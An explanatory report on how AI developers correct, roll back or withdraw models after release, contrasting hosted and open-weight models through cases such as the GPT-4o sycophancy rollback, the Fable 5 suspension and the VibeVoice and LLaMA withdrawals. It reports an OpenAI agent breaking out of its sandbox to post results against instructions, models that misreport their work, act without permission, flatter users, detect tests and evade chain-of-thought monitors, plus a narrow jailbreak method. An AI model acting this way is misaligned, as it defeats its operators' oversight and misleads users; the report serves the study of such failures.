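# Correcting AI models after release when their weights cannot be recalled

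## What it means to correct an AI model after release

Developers often find faults in AI models long after the public has started using them. Correcting a model after release means repairing it, restricting what people can do with it, or taking it out of use. Which of these a developer can do depends mostly on where the model runs. A company that runs a model on its own computers and lets people send it requests can switch every user to a repaired version overnight. If the company has instead published the model as a file, it can publish a better one, but everyone who downloaded the old file still has it.

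### Weights, hosts and derivatives

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and they determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it. The file can be fairly small. In August 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, put two models online for anyone to download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller one takes up less than 14 gigabytes and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

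An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes, while a closed model's weights stay with the developer. People often call open-weight models "open source", but that older term has stricter requirements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence prepared with help from more than 100 experts, notes that Meta's Llama models are not usually considered open source because they come with a restrictive licence and without the training code. For correction, the licence matters less than the fact that people outside the developer can have copies of the weights.

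A hosted model is one that users reach only through a provider's servers, either in a chat application or through an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests). Every closed model that the public can use is hosted. An open-weight model can be hosted too, and many people who use one never download it but pay a company to run it for them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper of October 2026, calls such companies inference providers. *2024 NTIA Response* (2024), from Hugging Face, which runs a large public site for sharing models, observes that for uses that need no customisation, a managed API with ample computing power makes a model much more widely available, whether or not its weights are public. One open-weight model may therefore run on any number of private machines and at several hosts, each of which can change it for its own customers.

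Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour. It costs very little compared with the original training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. A derivative is any model made from another model's weights by fine-tuning them, merging them with a second model's, compressing them to run on cheaper hardware, or editing them directly. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe how people upload derivatives that others then download and modify, without the original developer being told. Public repositories hold millions of models, and a substantial share of them descend from relatively few base releases. Some providers also let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, but those derivatives stay on the provider's servers, where the provider can switch them off.

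A safeguard is anything that makes a model refuse a harmful request or makes the system around it block one. Training puts some safeguards into the weights, and someone who holds the weights can try to train them out. Others run alongside the model on the host's machines, such as a classifier, which is a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers. A downloaded model doesn't include these. OpenAI warns in its model card that businesses running the two models may have to build extra protections to match those in its own service.

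### Iterative deployment

OpenAI has argued for years that releasing models is part of making them safe. It says that if a company releases them step by step, each somewhat more capable than the last, failures surface early, while they still do limited harm, and the company can fix them. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment". In March 2024, OpenAI (2024) described it to a US government inquiry as "gradually putting increasingly capable AI into people's hands" and repeated its 2023 argument that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post of March 2025, adopted the principle that, to make the next system safe, developers should "learn from the current system". In *Our principles*, an essay of April 2026, the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), traced the idea back to the release of GPT-2 in 2019 and promised that OpenAI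 would "learn quickly and course-correct". That November, he told the DealBook Summit that contact with the real world is the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), which relayed the remarks from The New York Times. OpenAI's anniversary post, *Ten years*, calls the strategy the industry standard.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives OpenAI's fullest example of correcting a model already in use. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods did things that OpenAI had not anticipated in its tests. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, added a monitor that judges whole sequences of actions rather than each action separately, and then restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards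 caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low in severity. The correction was real and quick, but it took place entirely inside the company, which could suspend the model at any time and graded the result itself.

"Iterative deployment" covers both using experience with a released model to improve the next one and repairing the released model itself. Developers can still learn from a model after publishing its weights, so OpenAI could write in 2024 that it had seen the benefits "across both product releases and weight releases". It had published GPT-2's weights in stages, starting with the smaller versions, and released the full model when it saw no significant misuse. But repairing a released model requires the developer to keep control of it. OpenAI recognized this in 2020, when it explained that it was offering GPT-3 only through an API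 partly for revenue and partly because, with an open release, "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". In the 2025 model card for its two downloadable models, OpenAI likewise wrote that attackers could fine-tune them and that it would be unable to add protections or revoke access.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its own history in the March 2025 post. Fortune (2025) reported that he read the post as favoring the release of a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That burden of proof is much easier to defend when the company can undo the release.

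### The correction loop

Correction takes four steps, together called the correction loop: someone detects a failure, someone makes a fix, the fix comes into use, and use of the faulty version ends. One company can carry out all four steps for a hosted closed model, but once a model's weights are published, the steps are split among different parties.

| Step | Hosted closed model | Open-weight model at a host | Open-weight copy on a user's own machine |
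|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a failure | The provider, from its traffic; users and outside testers, from the answers | The host, from its traffic; anyone who studies the weights | The user; anyone who studies the weights |
| Make a fix | The provider | The developer, the host or a third party | The developer, the user or a third party |
| Get the fix into use | The provider, for everyone at once | Each host, for its own customers | Each user, for that copy |
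| End use of the faulty version | The provider | Each host, on its own servers | Each user, for that copy; nobody, for all copies |

Openness helps, at least in part, with the first two steps. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that ran the 2024 inquiry, found that public weights let a broader range of people examine a model, test it under more conditions and write patches for it. *Public Safety*, a chapter of the resulting NTIA report, describes someone who builds an online therapy chatbot on an open model and adds filters for harmful mental-health content that a general-purpose developer might never have thought of. Bengio and colleagues agree that wider study makes finding a flaw more likely but does not guarantee it. Outsiders cannot see how people use the model, however. A provider that watches its traffic may notice one account probing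 for ways to write malware, but the developer of a downloaded model gets no such signal, and NTIA notes that modified versions are difficult to monitor unless their makers post them publicly.

The two kinds of release differ mainly at the third step. Bengio and colleagues note that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to all users, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Anyone holding a copy has to hear about the fix, want it, download it and replace the old version. Anyone who has built a derivative has more to do, because repairing the base model does not repair models already made from it. In the mixed case, each host can install the fix for its customers, and a few diligent hosts may cover a great deal of use. But they can update only the copies on their own servers, and a customer who dislikes the new version can move to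 another host or download the old one.

As for the fourth step, Bengio and colleagues state that once weights are available for public download, no one can roll back all existing copies. A developer, platform or authority can attempt a withdrawal, which means trying to end the model's availability. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misusers. Motivated people can still find a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere. NTIA reached the same view in 2024 and noted that it applies to all digital data in the internet age. A thief could also publish or use closed weights, but as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

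The uncorrected share measures the result of all four steps. It is F(t)/A(t), where F(t) is the use of faulty versions at time t and A(t) is all use of the model, including its derivatives. A provider that replaces a closed model and retires the old version brings the share to zero. Suppose instead that hosts carry 80 per cent of an open-weight model's use and all install the fix, and that half of the remaining use, on private machines, also moves to the new version. The uncorrected share is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. That may be a fine result if the fault was a tendency to get dates wrong. If the fault was a willingness to help with break-ins, that 10 per cent could account for most of the harm, because the people who want such help have a strong reason to stay on the old version.

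### Three kinds of failure

Much therefore depends on who wants the fix. Users themselves want some failures fixed, such as factual errors, botched calculations, and flattery, where a model tells people what they hope to hear. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that leading models still have trouble counting the objects in a picture. Since nobody benefits from a wrong count, users will report the error, and most will install an update that fixes it if the update takes little effort and breaks nothing else.

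Other failures involve a capability that works as intended but that some users want to misuse. Hackers working for several states used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. OpenAI and Microsoft could detect and disrupt them because the hackers had to send their requests to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI added that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the model on their own hardware without dealing with the company. An update can't prevent this kind of misuse if the user declines to install it. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

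Lastly, a model can act against the intentions of its operators, the people who run it or set it a task. OpenAI's long-running model did so in the episode that led to the pause in 2026. The company had it work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Under the contest's rules, entrants are meant to post on GitHub, where anyone can look. The model spent an hour searching for a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to keep it from the outside world, found one, and posted its results publicly. OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but other entrants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. Operators normally want this behaviour fixed as much as any defect, but it is hard to notice, and a person who runs a downloaded model at home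 may have no way to detect it.

OpenAI's 2025 list also includes misuse and misalignment, along with a broader category, societal disruption, which covers problems such as rising inequality. Repairing a single model would not correct problems of this broader kind.

A developer's correction record lists its past failures and whether, how fast and how fully it corrected each one. If a company has a good record with its hosted models, how much can we infer from that record about whether anyone will correct the failures of a model that the public can download?

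## How a hosted model is corrected

The provider of a hosted model has seven tools for correcting it: usage monitoring, account bans, system instructions, classifiers, retraining, rollback to an earlier version, and shutdown. Most work within hours or days. Retraining takes longer, but it is the only tool that can remove a fault from the model itself.

### The provider's tools

Usage monitoring comes first because the other tools depend on it. The provider stores requests and answers, and its staff and software search them for signs of misuse or malfunction. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began requiring 30 days' retention of customer data when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the policy has real drawbacks with customers but lets the company study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past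 a model's safeguards. OpenAI's protections for GPT-6 Astra, described in its *Safety overview* (September 2026), include monitoring how the model uses outside tools. Monitoring is continuous, but it doesn't change the model's behavior until someone acts on the findings.

A provider can usually act fastest by banning an account, which cuts the customer off immediately. But everyone else still gets the same model, and the banned customer may return under another name. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI can also take the milder step of applying stricter refusals to users it has flagged.

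System instructions are text that the provider places in front of every conversation to tell the model how to behave. The provider can change them by editing a document, so a correction can reach every user of a chat application within hours. However, this does not change the weights, so the underlying tendency can still produce the bad behaviour. Businesses that use the model through an API generally write their own instructions, so they may not get the correction.

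Classifiers act during the conversation, and the provider can train and install a new one without changing the main model. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier then unlocks something in that margin, such as routine bug-hunting, rather than something dangerous. However, a wider margin blocks more ordinary work. The main model also keeps all its abilities, so a jailbreak that gets completely past the classifier gives full access to them.

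Retraining changes the model's weights. The provider trains the model further on examples of the behaviour it wants, or rewards it for good answers, then tests the new version and replaces the old one. This usually takes weeks and can introduce new faults, since training that improves one kind of answer may make another worse.

A rollback puts an earlier version back into service, which takes about a day and requires no new training. It works only if an earlier version was acceptable, and users lose the update's improvements along with its fault. A shutdown takes hours and ends all use of the model at that provider. It does not fix the model, and customers who still have work to do will switch to another one.

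### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI used two of these tools within a day of each other. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it every few months. It began rolling out a new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI later admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post of 2 May 2025, that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April the company changed the system instructions, which dealt with much of the problem, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable, and it ended about five days after the first users received the new version.

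OpenAI also explained how the update had passed its checks. It had trained the new version with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The new version did well on the standard tests before launch, and users in a small trial liked it, perhaps because it praised them. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery, and it let the favourable trial outweigh the testers' concerns, a decision it later called wrong.

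The rollback was quick partly because people noticed the fault in their own conversations and complained in public within days. A fault that appears once in a million conversations, or only in work that nobody reads closely, would not have prompted such complaints. The rollback also could not help anyone who had already acted on the model's advice.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Fable 5 case involved a shutdown and a new classifier. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Fable has strong safeguards and was meant for the general public. Mythos went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work under Project Glasswing. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands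 of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

Researchers at Amazon found a narrower one. Anthropic says it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In response, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

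After the US government learned of the report, Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone the same day. Its other models stayed available.

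On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a selected group. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic promised only to restore access as quickly as possible for customers who use Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms.

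Fable came back with a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic states that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and many users had already complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad. Anthropic did not publish a rate for these false alarms alongside the 99 per cent figure, so it is hard to judge whether the trade-off was a good one.

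Anthropic took the model offline because a government order left it no practical alternative, but it added the classifier in response to the Amazon report. It objected publicly when it took the model down, and Bove, citing Politico, adds that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. A provider can install a classifier while a model stays in service. The 19 days therefore don't show how long the technical fix took, because they include the time that Anthropic and the government needed to review the evidence and settle terms.

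Anthropic also denied that the flaw was serious. It described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration as minor and previously known. It argued that regulators would essentially halt new releases across the industry if they recalled models over a single narrow jailbreak. Its best evidence was that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities when given the same task. These included Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities.

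Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is right, the jailbreak and its fix both made almost no difference to what attackers could do. The order and the classifier changed only Anthropic's service. Anyone who had downloaded Kimi K2.7 could keep finding the same flaws throughout, and no instruction to Anthropic could prevent that. Even Anthropic's customers lost little, because Fable's blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could also find the vulnerabilities.

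Outside researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Their verdict supports Anthropic's view of the original release, although it was Anthropic that reported it. It gives no reason to think that the new safeguards are much better than the old ones.

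The two sides had no agreed scale for settling the argument. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can get it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to cripple a power grid, as soon as it confirms their severity.

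### GPT-6.1 Astra, stopped before release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) quotes the company's explanation in the headline, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). She said it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

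OpenAI never released the model to the public. Its researchers raised their concerns during internal testing, and Zeff reported that the launch in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was still days or weeks away. None of the press accounts mentions customers with early access. OpenAI therefore had no users to move to another version when it halted the launch.

Reporters disagreed about whether the halt was temporary. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story, called it a delay. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future models instead. Later events fit Zeff's version better. On 17 November the company published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. (GPT-6.1 Terra, for which OpenAI published safety results in October, is a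 different model from the one it halted.)

Stopping a launch is the most complete correction available, because the faulty version never comes into use. Any developer can do this, and one that plans to publish its model's weights can do so until it publishes them. But the developer must still fix the fault in the next model, and OpenAI seems to have only partly succeeded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, relays OpenAI's finding that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want. However, the new models were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. This seems related to the dishonesty that helped to stop the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, though the two findings may differ greatly in degree.

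### Where hosted correction falls short

A provider can only correct problems that someone has noticed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, said of GPT-6.1 Astra that tests cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, said in the same collection that testing AI agents one at a time does not always predict how they will behave together.

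Detection may also be getting harder. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every pre-launch check. Mowshowitz still thinks monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

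Many fixes cover only the technique that prompted them. Anthropic's figure of over 99 per cent refers to the method in the Amazon report, and the company expects people to find other jailbreaks, probably including universal ones in time. Even with the reported method, repeated attempts might succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes one half at 69 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and monitoring should pick up 69 blocked requests from one account. Providers therefore layer their tools. Anthropic calls this approach "defense in depth", and so does OpenAI in *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November 2026. Because of these layers, a single blocking rate, however high, is a poor summary of how safe a service is.

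Retraining has a similar weakness. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not fix the cause, and asked for evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere. A fix also does not always carry over to the next model. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and had to adjust what the models refuse. Mowshowitz's reading was that this only partly made up the loss. A provider therefore has to retest for old faults each time it trains a new version.

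Some customers stay on older versions because they have built software on a model and want it to behave consistently. Providers commonly sell API access to dated versions and keep each one running for months or years. A repair to the newest version does not reach these customers until they switch to it or the provider retires the old one. The provider may not want to retire a version that people still use. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that it brought the model back for paying users within days. The uncorrected share of a hosted model can therefore stay above zero for a long time, although the provider can always reduce it.

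If somebody stole the weights, no ban, rollback or shutdown by the provider would affect the thief's copies. The provider would be in the same position as a company that had published its weights on purpose, except that it might not know about the theft.

A rival can also partly reproduce a hosted model without stealing it, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and developers often use it legitimately on their own models. OpenAI treats unauthorised distillation as a safety problem in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post of November 2026. It tries to protect individual requests and responses, and also investigates coordinated campaigns to collect answers in bulk. It takes particular care with the exact record of a model's reasoning, because that record could teach another model about cyberattacks.

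These defences work only while someone is collecting the model's answers. OpenAI can ban the accounts involved, but whoever ran them keeps the answers already collected. A model trained on those answers may have some of the original's abilities without its safeguards, and it will keep working after the provider fixes the original or switches it off.

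## What happens when published weights are withdrawn

Microsoft released a speech model called VibeVoice on 25 August 2025 and soon tried to withdraw part of it. The model reads a script aloud as a conversation of up to 90 minutes between as many as four speakers, and it can copy a real person's voice from a sample recording. On 5 September Microsoft explained on the project's GitHub page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and that it had removed the text-to-speech code. It gave no examples, but the model's terms prohibited cloning people's voices without their consent and passing off generated speech as genuine, so the misuse was probably of that sort.

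Microsoft removed both the code that turns a script into speech and the larger of the two sets of weights, VibeVoice-Large, a 17.6-gigabyte download. The guide *VibeVoice-TTS* now marks those weights "Disabled". Microsoft also switched off its online demo but kept linking to the smaller set, VibeVoice-1.5B. About a year after the release, Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* page on Hugging Face still offered all 5.4 gigabytes.

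This was an odd distinction to make because both versions clone voices in the same way, according to AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a mirror of the whole model family, and the larger one is only slightly better at natural rhythm and at keeping each speaker consistent. The smaller weights cannot run without code, but a volunteer group called vibevoice-community (2025) restored it almost immediately on a new GitHub page and later added tools for fine-tuning. Anyone can therefore combine the group's code with the weights Microsoft still distributes and clone voices as before.

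The large weights were back online just as fast. A Hugging Face user, aoi-ot, uploaded a copy on 4 September. AEmotion Studio says Microsoft removed the original a day later, whereas vibevoice-community dates the removal to 4 September at the latest, so the copy appeared either just before the removal or within hours of it. Microsoft had released everything under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the material without asking permission.

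Microsoft had added an inaudible watermark and a spoken notice that the audio is AI-generated, and it logged requests so it could look for patterns of abuse. The logging cannot continue when people run the model on their own machines, because a file of weights has no way to send Microsoft a record of how it is used. AEmotion Studio nevertheless asserts that all three precautions are part of the weights and so carry over to its mirror.

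Microsoft fixed the problem in its next release, VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller speech model published in December 2025. It comes with a fixed set of voices and without the component that would let users add their own. Microsoft gave the risk of deepfakes as one reason, according to ivanrdg's *VibeVoice*, a copy of the project page from that month. The older model continued to circulate without the fix.

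### Withdrawals since 2023

From 24 February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that a week later someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to the entire set. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no central server holds the file. Other users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked for their removal.

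Meta's notice to GitHub of 20 March (Meta, 2023) named a single repository and added that most of other users' copies of it infringed Meta's rights to the same extent. GitHub acted against the original and its copies, 403 repositories in all. This did not affect copies of the weights shared over BitTorrent. In June the two senators leading the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the model's "unrestrained availability" and asked what Meta had done to trace it. They accepted that open access helps outsiders find and fix weaknesses, but thought that, at least for the time being, companies could update and control centralised models more effectively.

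Microsoft released WizardLM-2, a language model from Microsoft Research Asia, on 15 April 2024 and deleted the official copies from GitHub and Hugging Face a few hours later. The team apologised the next day in a post that Android Authority reproduced. It said it had not released a model for months and had missed a required test for toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful output. Nobody had shown that the model was unsafe when Microsoft withdrew it.

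Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 within a few hours, but several people had already downloaded the model and posted it again, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, which concluded that nobody could now remove it from the internet. One upload, emsi's *WizardLM 2*, was still available in 2026 in the library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The hosting company OctoAI had put WizardLM-2 on its service at almost the moment Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept offering the model, tested it for toxicity itself, and published the results as *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. A host can thus run a check that the developer skipped, although OctoAI did so after its customers had access.

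The reason for a withdrawal is sometimes unclear. In late August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, from its Hugging Face page. Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for making explicit images, and its training data had included images of child abuse. One of the researchers, David Thiel, had called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce such images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. IEEE Spectrum raised the question of motive in *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Users uploaded replacements. flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes one as a mirror of the deprecated original, and ZXC172's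 *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes another as an archive made because Runway had taken its page down.

Google withdrew one way of using Gemma, its family of open-weight models, but left the weights available. In autumn 2025 US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a rape allegation against her, with links to news articles that did not exist. Google announced on 31 October that it had removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* quotes Google's explanation that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, a use the company had never intended. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API or download it.

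Senator Marsha Blackburn was not satisfied and wrote a second letter, which her office published as *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). She wrote that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, so the model that defamed her "has not been contained". She also said that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma. That figure may well count downloads rather than people, and one person or server can download a model many times, but even a small fraction of it would be far too many copies for Google to recall.

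She also observed that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not make up an allegation when asked the same question, and she took this as proof that Google could have prevented the fault. This is weaker evidence than she supposed, because Gemini may avoid the mistake through filters or web searches that run on Google's servers, outside the model. She was right, however, that removing Gemma from one website did not correct it anywhere else.

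### Why recall fails

A recall has to succeed with every holder of a copy, whereas a model needs only one copy to survive. Suppose that 1,000 people have downloaded a model, the developer asks all of them to delete it, and each does so with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004 per cent.

If 1,000 people hold a copy of the weights and each deletes it with probability 0.99, ten copies remain on average. If each of n holders independently keeps the file with probability q, the chance of a complete recall is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−qn) when q is small. For an even chance of deleting all 1,000 copies, each holder would have to comply with probability 0.9993. With a million holders, the required probability is 0.9999993, a level of compliance that no request to the public achieves.

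Real holders don't decide independently, and this can help a recall or defeat it. If many copies sit on one company's servers, a single decision can remove them all, as happened to the 403 repositories on GitHub. A recall could succeed completely if every copy were on one platform. But some holders intend to keep the file whatever anyone asks. With even one such holder, the probability that every copy is deleted is close to zero, even if everyone else complies. Such holders came forward within about a day for VibeVoice, and about as quickly for WizardLM-2.

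People also make copies of copies. One of the later VibeVoice uploads, Vladiussion's *VibeVoice*, is a duplicate of aoi-ot's duplicate. If the developer gets 990 of 1,000 copies deleted and one of the remaining ten people posts the file on a popular site, there may be 1,000 copies again within a week. Fine-tuned versions add more copies under other names.

Still, the number of surviving copies is a poor guide to how much harm they do, because the uncorrected share depends on use. Files forgotten on old hard drives add nothing to it. A developer that can't delete every copy of a model may be able to reduce how many people run it.

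### What withdrawal still achieves

The most immediate effect is inconvenience. Many programs fetch a model automatically from a fixed address and break when that address stops working. After Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned other users in *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down* that the address no longer worked and that they should use another. A programmer can fix this by changing one line. Gemma's removal from AI Studio inconvenienced casual users more. Someone who had been typing questions into a web page now had to write a program that used the API, run the weights on their own machine, or find another company that hosted them.

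Bengio and colleagues regard removal from the main sites as a significant barrier to casual misuse. The VibeVoice figures fit that view but don't prove it. Vladiussion's copy of the large weights had three downloads in the month before someone recorded the page, and no hosting company offered to run it. In Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face, the download counters in 2026 showed 35,100 for VibeVoice-1.5B and 649,000 for VibeVoice-Realtime, which comes with fixed voices. Most people seem to use what the developer currently promotes. However, the Realtime model is also faster and smaller, which alone might explain its popularity, and other copies of the large weights may have had many more downloads than Vladiussion's.

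A developer that withdraws a model also stops fixing its bugs and answering questions about it, and the model gradually falls behind newer ones. ZXC172 describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as several major generations out of date. Volunteers can replace some of this support. For VibeVoice, vibevoice-community runs a discussion server, advises on unstable Chinese speech, and has added fine-tuning, so in some respects users got better support after the withdrawal than before.

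As a model ages, some users are more likely to leave it than others. A designer who wants attractive pictures will switch to a newer image generator, but someone who wants abusive pictures has a reason to prefer an old, lightly filtered model, because newer ones may refuse. Withdrawing a model's weights has a similarly uneven effect, so it may reduce total use a great deal but harmful use much less.

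Frequent withdrawals also encourage ordinary users to keep copies as a sensible precaution, which increases the number of copies a later recall would have to reach. VentureBeat's *Developers beware* concluded from the Gemma affair that businesses should save their projects before a provider removes a model. Users who rely on a provider's servers can also lose a model without any scandal. In *Gemma 3 API not working*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users reported that requests to the hosted Gemma 3 had started failing while Gemma 4 still worked, and one wished Google had kept the older model. The failures would not have affected anyone running Gemma 3 on their own machine.

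### Legal tools

Developers and governments have four main legal means of ending a model's availability. Each binds different people.

| Tool | Whom it binds | Does it reach copies already downloaded? |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a licence | People and companies that accepted the licence | It may end their right to use a copy, if a court upholds the licence; it deletes nothing |
| Platform takedown | The platform, on its own servers | No |
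| EU request to withdraw or recall a model | The provider that placed the model on the EU market | Only so far as the provider can persuade holders to act |
| US export controls | People and companies subject to US law, when they transfer controlled items | No; they can restrict further transfers |

**Ending a licence.** Developers usually attach conditions to their weights, and in principle a user who breaks them loses permission to use the model. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would enforce this. They argue that weights are largely functional, since they amount to a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright law does not protect purely functional things. Without copyright, the developer may have no rights to license. The developer could still sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds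 only the parties to it, so it would not bind somebody who got the file over BitTorrent without agreeing to any terms.

Nobody had properly tested the question when Henderson and Lemley wrote. Developers had suspended accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction, despite having plenty of opportunity. Licences for Stable Diffusion models, for example, prohibit harassing or exploiting people, and many users openly broke them by making sexual images of real people. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued the owners of websites that offered such images. That suit targeted the misuse and would leave the weights in circulation.

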